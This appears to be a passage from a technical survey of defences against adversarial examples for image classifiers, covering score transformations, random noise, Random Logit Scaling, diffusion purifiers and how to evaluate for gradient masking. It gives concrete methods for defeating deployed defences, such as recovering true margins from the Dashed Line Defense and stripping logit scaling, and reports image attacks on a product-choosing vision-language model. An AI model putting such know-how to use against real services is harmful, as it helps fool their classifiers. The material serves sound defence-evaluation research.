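### Recovering the true margin

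An attacker who knows τ and h has a much cheaper option. Fu and colleagues argue that the defence works because the attacker can't tell which branch a returned margin comes from. But the branches never overlap. Within each interval, the lower branch returns at most B + hτ and the upper branch at least that much. With the default settings, the attacker divides the returned margin by 6 and looks at the remainder v. If v is below 1.8, the answer comes from the lower branch, and the true margin is

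L = B + 6 − v/0.3.

Otherwise it comes from the upper branch, and

L = B + (v − 1.8)/0.7.

For the trapped image in the example, the returned margin of 7.23 gives B = 6 and v = 1.23, so L = 6 + 6 − 4.1 = 7.9. The same calculation turns 7.74 into 6.2, so the attacker can tell that the rejected image was better. This calculation takes one query per image and doesn't require knowing S.

If the service returns precise scores, Square Attack with this conversion makes exactly the same decisions as it would on the undefended network. This follows from the definition of the defence, so it doesn't depend on how the network behaves. The accuracy of WideResNet-50 under attack would be 1.6%, not 72.3%. AAA-linear has the same weakness.

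Fu and colleagues found a related weakness in the random version. An attacker can repeat a query until both possible answers have appeared, then use only the larger one, which rises with the true margin. They say this takes 5 queries on average for p = 0.5, but the correct average is 3, the same as for tossing a fair coin until both sides appear. They recommend the fixed version because of this weakness. But the two branches have the same separate ranges in both versions, so an attacker needs only one query against either.

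Keeping τ and h secret would delay the attacker only slightly. At the decision boundary the true margin is 0, and both branches return hτ, which is 1.8 by default. The attacker can find a boundary point by bisection, using only labels, and read this value there. Close to the boundary, the returned margins lie on two straight lines, one rising at 0.7 times the true slope and the other falling at 0.3 times the true slope. The ratio of these slopes gives h = 0.3, and dividing 1.8 by h gives τ = 6. The attacker has to do this only once per service, however many images they attack.

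A second way to get around the defence is to use the scores of the other classes. The service changes only the winning score, so on an image of an airplane the difference between the "ship" and "truck" logits is still exact. An attacker can follow that difference without knowing any of the settings. It is a less direct guide than the margin, because making an image look more like a ship than a truck doesn't necessarily make it look less like an airplane.

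As of December 2026, there seem to be no published attacks on the Dashed Line Defense and no later statements about it from its designers, who presented it at a conference in May. In later work on score transformations, Dashtbani and colleagues and Javeri and colleagues don't test the Dashed Line Defense. Both groups compare their defences with AAA and with several methods that add random noise.

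A designer could prevent attackers from recovering the margin exactly by letting the branches overlap, so that one returned value corresponds to several true ones. Rounding the scores would make the recovered margin even less precise, because converting a returned value from the lower branch multiplies any error by 3.3. Both changes protect the margin by discarding information, which honest users also lose. A service that discards all of this information returns only the label.

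## Random transformations and generative purifiers

An attacker who works out the formula of a fixed score transformation can undo it on every later query. Designers can make this harder by making the service answer the same query differently each time. They have added randomness to images, internal activations and scores. Most purifiers, which rebuild an image with a generative model, are also random. The protection depends largely on how many queries an attacker needs to average out the randomness.

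### Noise and repeated queries

Suppose a service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every margin it returns, and one step of an attack lowers the true margin by 0.02. The attacker compares two noisy answers, so the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1, or 0.14, which is seven times the true change. The attacker therefore picks the better image only 56% of the time.

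This noise resembles a jump to an attacker who makes one comparison. Halving the probe radius halves the true change but not the noise, so the slope estimate gets worse as the probes get shorter. Unlike the error from a jump, though, the noise changes each time a query is repeated, so averaging k answers reduces it to 0.1/√k. The difference between two such averages has noise of √2 × 0.1/√k, which equals the true change of 0.02 at k = 50. The comparison is right 84% of the time with 50 repeats of each query, and 98% of the time with 200.

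Repeating queries is rarely the most efficient way to overcome the noise. A proposal that moves the margin by 0.08, as a well-placed square patch can, needs only about 3 repeats for the same reliability. An attacker who estimates gradients needs fewer queries when testing new directions than when repeating old ones. By the formula given earlier for k-WTA networks, the attack takes 51 times as many queries as it would without noise if it measures each direction once, and 100 times as many if it measures each direction 50 times.

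Noise causes another problem for random search. Square Attack normally stores the lowest margin it has seen and compares every proposal with it, so a single answer that is low by chance can block later progress. After 100 proposals that change nothing, the stored margin is typically 0.25 below the true margin. A proposal that lowers the true margin by 0.02 then has about a 1% chance of returning a value below the stored one. The attacker can avoid this by querying the current image again for each comparison, which doubles the number of queries.

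### Random image transformations

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) applies the same averaging to gradients. If a defence applies a randomly chosen transformation t to the image, the attacker targets the average output over all the transformations it might choose. For transformations without jumps,

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

so the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient through each and averages the results. An attacker with only query access averages returned scores instead.

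Random resizing and padding, which Xie and colleagues published in 2018, was one of the first defences broken using EOT. It enlarges each photograph by a small random amount and places it at a random position in a blank frame. The defence came second in a 2017 competition, but Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce its accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0%, with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

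Later defences used more transformations. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which draws several transformations from a large pool, including blurs, colour changes, crops and JPEG compression, and applies them in random order. They reported that BaRT was 24 times as accurate under attack as earlier defences. Some of the transformations have no useful derivative, so the team tested BaRT with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation.

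In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and compared several ways of computing the gradient. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, the attacker uses exact gradients wherever they exist and the trained imitations elsewhere.

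| Transformations in the pool | Clean images | Trained imitations | Derivative of 1 | Exact where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 88.1 | 52.3 | 36.5 | 25.2 |
| The 21 differentiable ones | 87.4 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 26.1 |

The trained imitations worked less well than treating every derivative as 1. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation can depend only on input pixels less than 11 positions away, while a crop can move pixels much further. Removing all five non-differentiable transformations left accuracy under the strongest attack almost unchanged, so they had made the defense harder to evaluate but practically no more robust.

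Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence they could from differentiable transformations alone, tuning the strength and frequency of each automatically. On Imagenette, its accuracy was 89.0% on clean images, 85.5% under AutoAttack combined with EOT, and 70.8% under a standard EOT attack. An attack with a different loss function and a better optimiser, which coped with the noisy gradients, reduced accuracy to 6.3%. The defence had no discontinuities, so randomness alone had made it look robust. The new attack improved less on the standard one on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy to 29.9% compared with 33.8%.

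Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that many random preprocessing defences have too little randomness to stop even ordinary projected gradient descent without EOT. They also described a trade-off in which the designer keeps clean accuracy by training the network to treat all transformed versions of an image alike, but the better this works, the more likely a perturbation that fools the network on one version is to fool it on the others.

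### Noise aimed at query attacks

Defences against query attacks can use much weaker randomness, because they only have to disturb comparisons between similar images. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) points out that these attacks assume the returned output belongs exactly to the image the attacker sent. Adding a little noise to the image breaks that assumption. The paper tests this defence against eight attacks and reports that it neutralises most of them while nearly preserving accuracy.

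Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the same design. A service can't easily tell malicious queries from ordinary ones, so it adds noise νv to every image, where v is a fresh set of bell-curve random numbers. An attacker who estimates the gradient then computes

[L(x + μu + νv₁) − L(x + νv₂)] u / μ.

On a linear network, this takes 1 + 2ν²/μ² times as many probes as without the defence, where μ is the probe radius. For ν = 0.01, one of the settings that Qin and colleagues use, the factor is 1.2 at a radius of 0.031 but 201 at a radius of 0.001. The defence therefore mostly hinders attacks that use short probes. A larger ν would also hinder attacks with longer probes, but it would make the network misclassify more clean images.

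Aithal and Li's Boundary Defense (2022) instead adds noise to the logits, and the Randomized Feature Defense of Hung-Quang and colleagues (2024) adds it to the activations of a layer inside the network. Dashtbani and colleagues compared these defences with their own, Random Logit Scaling, on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.05. The table gives the success rate of Square Attack in percent when the attacker averages 1, 10 or 25 answers for each image queried. Attacks in the first two columns ran for at most 1,000 steps, and the last column comes from a separate run.

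| Defence | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | 1 answer | 10 answers | 25 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.78 | 56.8 | 82.7 | 97.0 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 3.44 | 57.0 | 74.2 | 94.9 |
| Noise on activations | 0.64 | 58.9 | 71.6 | 84.9 |
| Noise on logits | 0.44 | 56.5 | 69.9 | 87.2 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 40.5 | 55.5 | 62.5 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 36.3 | 42.5 | 75.7 |

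Averaging 25 answers per image restores most of the attack's success against the three kinds of added noise. But averaging 100 lowered the success rate against the weaker input noise to 83.7%, probably because the query budget then allowed too few attack steps.

The type of attack matters as much as the number of repeats. With up to 10,000 queries and no deliberate averaging, input noise at ν = 0.01 cut the success rate of Bandits from 100% to 46.6%, but that of NES only from 99.5% to 96.3%. A test that included only Bandits would have made this defence look strong. NES combines 30 samples into each step, which cancels some of the noise, though its average number of queries still rose from 347 to 528.

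### When noise helps the attacker

Some defences, such as that of Zhang and Liang (2019), add Gaussian noise to the image and then quantise it. Noise added before a quantiser acts as dither, which makes the quantiser's average output vary smoothly with the input, so the combination is not necessarily stronger than either part.

A 5-bit filter has levels 0.032 apart. Without noise, a small change to a pixel value in the middle of a step doesn't change the output, however often the attacker repeats the query. With input noise of 0.016, half a step, the average output follows the input almost exactly, as in the staircase example, so repeating a query gives the attacker information that the fixed filter would have hidden.

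The same holds for any transformation that follows the noise. An attacker who probes at radius μ measures, on average, the slope of the loss smoothed over a radius of √(μ² + ν²). The defender's noise therefore provides some of the smoothing that the attacker would otherwise need longer probes to get. Each answer is noisier, so the attack may still need more queries, but the flat stretches no longer block it. Noise that the service adds after rounding doesn't remove the flat stretches, because the average output stays constant within each step.

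### Random Logit Scaling

Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by one random number m. The service draws a new m for each query from a uniform range such as 0.5 to 10. Because m is positive, the order of the classes never changes, so the defence does not reduce accuracy. For the same reason, it gives no protection against label-only attacks, like the score transformations in the previous section.

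Instead, it distorts confidence. For the ResNet-18 with 95.53% accuracy, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rises from 2.7% to 4.0% with a range of 0.5 to 10, and to 4.5% with a range of 0.5 to 1,000. The 4.5% gap equals the network's error rate, which is the gap a service would have if it reported 100% confidence for every image. When the range is this wide, m is almost always large enough to push the winning probability to nearly 1, so an honest user learns little more than the label.

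The wide range also interferes with random search in the way described above. If the true margin hardly changes, query t has a 1/t chance of setting a new record low, so a search accepts only about six or seven of its first 1,000 proposals. The query counts fit this account. With one answer per image, successful runs of Square Attack against the widest range averaged only 10 queries, because the attack rarely succeeded on an image unless it did so almost at once.

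In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, NES fooled the ResNet-18 on 79.4% of images with the narrow range and 73.0% with the wide one, without averaging repeated answers or using any knowledge of the defence. This is evidence against their interpretation of the small gain from larger query budgets as a sign of genuine robustness.

An attacker who knows the design can remove the randomness without averaging. Suppose the airplane image has logits of 5.1 for "airplane", 3.4 for "ship" and 1.1 for "truck". The ratio

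(5.1 − 3.4) / (5.1 − 1.1) = 0.425

stays the same whatever m is, because m multiplies both differences. In general, the attacker divides the margin by the gap between the first and third classes. The result is an exact, repeatable loss that reaches zero precisely where the label changes, and it takes one query per image. AutoAttack already includes a loss of this form, which Croce and Hein chose because it ignores the scale of the logits.

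This attack fits the setting in which Dashtbani and colleagues tested their defence, where the service returns scaled logits and the attacker knows everything except m. The defence adds no noise to the ratio, but experiments would be needed to show how efficient a search on it would be. If the service returned only probabilities, the attacker could compute the same ratio from their logarithms. If a large m made the smaller probabilities round to zero, the attacker would repeat the query until a smaller m came up.

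### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

A purifier is meant to remove the perturbation by replacing the image with a similar one to which a generative model assigns high probability. PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues published in 2018, uses a model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. It goes through the image in order and changes each value to the most likely one within a set distance. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes 3,072 steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones and has a finite set of possible results.

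Song and colleagues reported that their generative purifier achieved 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating the purifier's long computation by using BPDA with a derivative of 1, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues proposed in the same year for handwritten digits, replaces the input with a generated image. Its generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). For each input, the defence searches for the z that makes G(z) most similar to the input, then classifies G(z).

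Athalye and colleagues attacked this design by searching the generator's own outputs for misclassified images close to the original. They found that a perfect purifier would have 0% accuracy under this attack, because it would return such images unchanged. The real search for z is imperfect and altered many of these images, so the attack failed in practice. A second attack using BPDA reduced accuracy to 55%. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining protection therefore came from errors in its own optimisation.

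### Diffusion and energy-based purifiers

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds enough noise to the input to obscure the adversarial perturbation but not the main content, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The classifier receives only the result. DiffPure draws new noise for every query, so the same input gives a slightly different image each time.

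Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used an energy-based model, a network U that assigns low values to natural images. Their purifier repeats the step

x ← x − (η²/2) ∇U(x) + ηz

1,500 times, where η is the step size and z is fresh noise. They averaged the classifier's output over many purified copies, so that an unlucky draw would not count as a successful attack.

Both designs can mask gradients without a discontinuity. Repeated steps can make gradients vanish or explode, and even a factor of 0.99 per step multiplies to about 0.0000003 over 1,500 steps. Memory is a more practical obstacle, because computing the gradient in the standard way requires storing the internal results of every step, which soon exceeds the capacity of a graphics processor. Evaluators therefore approximated the gradient, and a defence could look robust only because the approximation was poor.

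### Exact gradients through long computations

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested how much this mattered in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Hill had also designed the energy-based purifier. Their program saves only the intermediate images and the random numbers. It then works backward through the steps, recomputing each one and multiplying its gradient into the total. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps processor memory constant. In their tests, the standard method ran out of memory somewhere above 150 steps.

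They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent and averaging gradients over 20 purifications at each step. The table gives the defended systems' accuracy in percent, with each prediction averaged over 50 purifications.

| Purifier | Clean images | Under BPDA | Under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, continuous time (DiffPure) | 93.3 | 86.1 | 41.8 |
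| Diffusion, discrete steps | 90.8 | 76.5 | 35.5 |
| Energy-based, smooth network | 84.5 | 49.8 | 6.1 |

Nie and colleagues had reported 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure, using the adjoint method, which approximates gradients to save memory. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy with a ResNet-50 fell from the reported 40.93% to 22%, though the test used only 100 images. BPDA had worked well enough on PixelDefend but was a very weak attack on diffusion purifiers. Exact gradients were usable despite the long computation, so approximation, rather than vanishing gradients, was the main cause of the inflated figures.

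Random predictions can also make an attack look too strong. An evaluator who stops at the first misclassified draw may record a success on an image that the system classifies correctly most of the time. The earlier DiffAttack had reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues saved the attacked images and averaged 50 new purifications of each, accuracy was 61.57%. In three repeats on 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per prediction and from 55% to 58% with 50.

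The 6.1% accuracy is for a version of the energy-based model that Du and colleagues retrained with a smooth activation function. If U uses piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, its slope ∇U is constant on each linear piece and jumps between pieces. The derivative of every purification step is then exactly 1 almost everywhere, so an exact gradient is no better than BPDA with a derivative of 1. This would explain why Du and colleagues measured 53.5% when they re-evaluated the original, non-smooth model, close to the 54.9% that Hill and colleagues had reported. The smooth version's low accuracy suggests that the original is also vulnerable, but confirming this would require an attack that measures finite changes. Du and colleagues leave non-smooth activations to future work.

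### Purifiers in 2026

Evaluations of new purifiers now commonly use exact gradients with EOT. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides parts of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Perturbations make the reconstruction worse, so the purifier adjusts the image until the reconstruction improves. The best version was 93.11% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 62.13% accurate under 200 steps of gradient descent with EOT at 8/255. The paper lists 42.20% for DiffPure, close to Du and colleagues' figure.

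Dou and colleagues also say that their purifier is more robust than adversarial training, because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.83%, compared with 63.35% for the best adversarially trained network. But they note that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models. The purifier's 62.13% accuracy under the stronger attack would make the two approaches about equally robust. Even that figure may be too high, because each adjustment uses only the sign of a gradient, and the sign changes abruptly. Exact derivatives don't reflect those jumps, so it would be useful to test the purifier with an attack based on finite changes.

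Another approach is to remove the randomness. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) moves the image to a nearby point that a generative model can reconstruct well from noisy copies, using the same noise every time. Hoang and colleagues argue that random purifiers lose most of their robustness when the attacker knows the random numbers in advance, and quote accuracies of 16.8% and 4.98% for two diffusion purifiers in that case. This suggests that much of the measured robustness comes from the randomness rather than from removing the perturbation. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that few real attackers could predict the random numbers. The accuracies are therefore a lower limit for a service that draws new numbers each time, because a perturbation made for one set may fail on the next.

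PurSAMERE kept 69.08% accuracy under attack and 85.68% on clean images. But Hoang and colleagues computed gradients only by BPDA with a derivative of 1. Against DiffPure, that method left accuracy at 86%, while exact gradients reduced it to 42%. The 69.08% figure is therefore weak evidence of PurSAMERE's accuracy under a stronger attack.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers in front of a vision-language model, rather than a classifier. The model chose one of five products on a shop page, and the attacker could change one product photograph by up to 64/255, enough for people to notice. One diffusion purifier kept 87.5% accuracy when the attacker didn't know about it and 57.5% when the attacker optimised through it. A version of this purifier that used more noise kept 80.8%. Under the same two attacks, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with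 JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise. Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' figures as upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them. With only 60 pages, each figure is also uncertain by about ten percentage points.

### Purifiers under query-only attack

Nearly all of this evidence comes from attackers with full access to the model, although Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which needs only scores, against PixelDefend in 2018. Black-box evidence on modern purifiers is limited. Dou and colleagues tested purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with Square Attack and a label-only attack called RayS. DiffPure had 89.15% accuracy on clean images, 89.15% under Square Attack and 90.51% under RayS. Dou and colleagues' own best purifier had 93.11% accuracy on clean images, 93.27% under Square Attack and 93.03% under RayS.

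Accuracy that stays level or rises under attack suggests that the attacks made no progress. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the defence, so it had no reason to average answers or lengthen the probes. Square Attack was also weak here, leaving the undefended network with 19.15% accuracy, compared with 0.09% in the AAA experiments at the same budget. The results show that a purifier stops an ordinary query attack, as plain input noise often does, but the tests didn't measure how many queries an attacker would need if it allowed for the randomness.

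The service's own averaging would affect that number. In tests by Du and colleagues, averaging 50 purifications per prediction raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89% to 93%. It also divides the noise in the returned scores by about seven, a reduction that took 50 repeats of each query in the example at the start of this section. A service that averages therefore spares the attacker those repeats and does the extra computing itself. Dou and colleagues measured about 82 seconds for DiffPure to purify a batch of 32 ImageNet photographs. At that rate, 10,000 queries would take roughly seven hours of computing with one purification each, and about two weeks with 50 each.

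## How to test a defence that may be masking gradients

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is poor, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which. Many of the high accuracy figures in earlier sections came from attacks that followed misleading gradients or stopped too early. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that a lack of rigour in evaluations has often held back progress, even on small perturbations. An evaluator who suspects gradient masking therefore has to find out why each attack failed.

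### The order of the tests

The evaluator first fixes the threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may do. Athalye and colleagues list what it should cover: whether the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, its training method and data, and the defence's random numbers or only their distribution, and whether queries return scores or labels. They find a threat model convincing only if the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. The robustness claim should be specific enough to refute, such as 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker who sees scores and sends up to 10,000 queries per image. The evaluator should set the query budget before testing, because otherwise they could stop the attack just before it starts to succeed.

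As a control, the evaluator next runs every attack on the undefended network, in exactly the form prepared for the defence. An attack that fails there provides little evidence about the defence. Simulated annealing, for example, left an undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy. Adapting an attack to the defence can also weaken it, because averaging many outputs per image leaves fewer queries for attack steps.

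To help identify what is blocking the attack, the evaluator then varies the probe radius while keeping the number of queries fixed. For the 3-bit filter, whose levels are 0.143 apart, the radius might range from 0.0001 to 0.3. For a score transformation, the relevant distance is how far the probes move the margin relative to the length of the defence's intervals.

| Obstacle to short probes | Effect of longer probes | Effect of repeating each query |
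|---|---|---|
| Flat steps, as in rounding | Help once they reach about half a step | None |
| Fresh noise in the scores | Help steadily | Helps |
| A jump against the trend | Help once the trend outweighs the jump | None |
| A sawtooth with no overall trend | Little or none | None |
| None (a smooth network) | Eventually harmful, because of curvature | None |

If the best radius is much longer with the defence than without it, the defence was masking a slope that still exists. If no radius works, the evaluator needs an attack that doesn't estimate slopes, or one that undoes the transformation.

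For a randomised defence, the evaluator doubles the number of random draws per attack step until accuracy stops changing, then tests the final images on new draws. Otherwise, a lucky draw can make a failed attack look successful. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that used so few random samples that it mislabelled unaltered MNIST digits in 5–10% of attempts. Submitting the same unaltered digit repeatedly would eventually have counted as a successful attack.

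The attack also has to run until it stops improving. One defence, Ensemble Diversity, trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. Its designers reported 48% accuracy after 10 steps of gradient descent, but Pintor and colleagues measured 0% after 100 steps. If the claim includes a query limit, running the attack past that limit is also useful. The defence was only slowing the attack if accuracy keeps falling. If accuracy levels off, the search is probably stuck and the evaluator should try a different attack.

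An evaluator needs score-based, label-only and transfer attacks as well as gradient attacks, because masking can defeat a white-box attack and leave a black-box one working. Mahmood and colleagues point out that adversarial examples therefore break a rule from cryptology, that a system which withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. The variety of attacks matters more than the number. The original evaluation of Ensemble Diversity used three gradient attacks so similar that, according to Tramèr and colleagues, if one failed the others probably would too.

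Finally, an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools 40 of 100 images, another fools 35, and 15 images are fooled by both. Separately, the attacks leave 60% and 65% accuracy. But an attacker can try both, which fools 60 images and leaves 40% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this per-image worst case instead of the accuracy under the best single attack.

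### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues describe five results that suggest masked gradients.

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than one with many steps | The longer attack is stuck in a local minimum |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack | The exact gradient is a poor guide |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited perturbation budget | The attack misses adversarial examples that must exist |
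| Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points, finds errors that a gradient attack misses | Errors lie nearby, but the gradient doesn't lead to them |
| A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The search isn't using the extra room |

The third sign is close to a proof. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, including one the network puts in a different class, so accuracy must be zero. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network then gives them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10%.

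A defence based on error-correcting codes was reported to keep nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, so the attack used to test it had missed an adversarial example on at least 30% of the images. The paper nevertheless cited the fall in accuracy as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. The implementation applied a squashing function, a logarithm, a conversion to probabilities and another logarithm, which made the computed gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps and targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five restarts per class. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

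Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs of gradient masking may not appear in every case. Most of the signs come from comparing one attack with another, so they can't be seen if all the attacks fail for the same reason. For example, one detector adds noise to each image and rejects the image if the scores shift too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the evaluation. They then made images by matching their logits to those of a clean image from another class, averaging over the noise. These images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them.

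Some signs are also uninformative for particular attacks. HopSkipJump starts from a misclassified image, so it always succeeds with an unlimited budget, whatever the defence does. Random sampling can't find errors that are too rare, such as those in the needle function described earlier. Comparing white-box with black-box attacks reveals little about a score transformation, because a white-box attacker reads the true margin. For these defences, it is better to compare label-only with score-based attacks. An attacker who receives scores can always ignore them, so if the label-only attack does better with the same number of queries, the scores are misleading the score-based attack.

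### How Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and found that every one had substantially lower accuracy under attack than its designers had claimed. They chose the defences for variety, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, but they chose them before attacking any and reported every case. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied, and all of them accepted that the attacks worked.

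For each defence, they read the paper and the code and listed reasons it might fail. They tested the simplest ideas first, then chose a loss and a method of optimising it, and used what they learned from each failed attempt to revise the attack. None of this required a new technique. They concluded that designers already had the necessary tools but were using them badly, often by reusing an attack built for an earlier defence.

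One of the lessons Tramèr and colleagues draw about masked gradients is to attack the complete system, including any preprocessor. A defence called Robust Sparse Fourier Transform compresses and restores each image before classification. Its designers had tested it only on adversarial examples made for the network without the preprocessor. Every step of the preprocessor is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues could run an existing attack through it. That attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

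The loss should also be consistent, so that a better value always means a stronger attack. AAA and the Dashed Line Defense return margins that don't meet this requirement. A lower returned margin can go with a higher true one, so even a perfect optimiser could choose the wrong image.

A loss can also be consistent but hard to optimise. In one network trained with an unusual loss, the largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200. The other classes then had probabilities of around 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so a loss based on probabilities had almost no usable gradient. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. The network classifies an image by finding the nearest of ten fixed points in its internal representation, so Tramèr and colleagues minimised the distance to each wrong point directly, which reduced accuracy to below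 0.5%.

They also advise keeping attacks simple, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails. Their own attacks were simpler than those the designers had run, and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent.

### Checking the attack automatically

In 2019, researchers published guidelines for evaluating defences, but Pintor and colleagues note that most designers neglected them because they were hard to apply. Pintor's team therefore developed six automated checks for common evaluation mistakes.

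| Check | Condition that triggers it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% on average within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image | Return the best image found |
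| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no perturbation limit | Change the loss |

The evaluator runs the first two checks on a few images before the main attack, since a fault found by either would make a full run pointless. The next three follow the attack. If they find no fault and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the last check.

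Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of several broken defences on 100 images each, then repaired the attacks. They also tried two versions of AutoPGD, a gradient attack that sets its own step size. The table shows each defence's accuracy under attack, using the lower of the two results for AutoPGD.

| Defence | Original attack | AutoPGD | Repaired attack | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
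| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% | Unstable arithmetic |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% | No averaging |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | Too few steps |
| JPEG with an altered output layer | 74% | 51% | 1% | Attack left out the defence |
| Rejection of unusual inputs | 75% | 2% | 3% | Attack drawn into the rejection class |

A standard attack sometimes worked as well as the repaired one, but the evaluator could not have known in advance which version to trust. With defensive distillation, the network kept 99% accuracy under one version of AutoPGD and 0% under the other. Against the JPEG defence, AutoPGD could run only on the undefended network, so most of the images it produced did not fool the defended one.

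The checks can miss problems. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this by comparing them to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that none remain. The Dashed Line Defense would probably pass the first two checks, because its exact slope is never zero and a random change with an ℓ2 length of 0.001 moves the airplane's true margin by only about 0.00002, roughly a thousandth of the distance to the nearest switch between branches. Repeating the second check at several radii would reveal the switches.

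A positive result is also hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD without a perturbation limit on six models that other researchers had published as robust. They used ten images per model, and the attack failed on at least two of them for every model. They call these models' evaluations unreliable. The failures show that the attack can be improved, but not how much a better attack would reduce accuracy within the usual perturbation limit.

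### The checks in a 2026 evaluation

In 2026, Lin and colleagues ran two such checks on their own attack against purifiers placed in front of a model that picks products on a shop page. The attack computed exact gradients through the purifiers and took 60 steps. To test convergence, they continued it to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0% with the main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, and from 95% to 80% with a simpler purifier that uses one fixed noise level. The attack on the simpler purifier had clearly stopped too early, so the 50.8% accuracy measured with that purifier in the main adaptive test is probably too high.

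To test for gradient masking, they attacked 10 pages with increasing perturbation budgets.

| Budget | Divide-and-Conquer | Fixed noise level |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

Accuracy hardly changed when the budget tripled from 8/255 to 24/255, which is the fifth warning sign. But with only 10 pages, each page counts for ten percentage points, so a moderate fall could easily go unnoticed. For an ordinary ten-class classifier, 30–35% accuracy at 128/255 would be a clear failure by the grey-image argument. It is less conclusive here because the attacker controls only one of five product photographs, and turning that one grey wouldn't make the model choose it.

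The results of the two checks are also hard to reconcile. The convergence check used a budget of 64/255 and still left 95.0% accuracy for Divide-and-Conquer, while the masking check left 70% at 8/255. Unless the pages differed greatly, the attack did worse with eight times the budget. Both checks used gradient attacks, so it would be useful to add a search based on finite changes.

### Is a higher query cost a form of robustness?

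Evaluators disagree about what to conclude when an attack succeeds but takes far longer. Athalye and colleagues hold that slowing an attack down adds no robustness, and they consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computation artificially, for example to fewer than several thousand steps.

This is the right standard for a white-box claim, because the attacker runs the model on private hardware, computing gets cheaper, and one adversarial example can be reused. It is also right for any claim that adversarial examples don't exist. A test that stops early can't support either claim.

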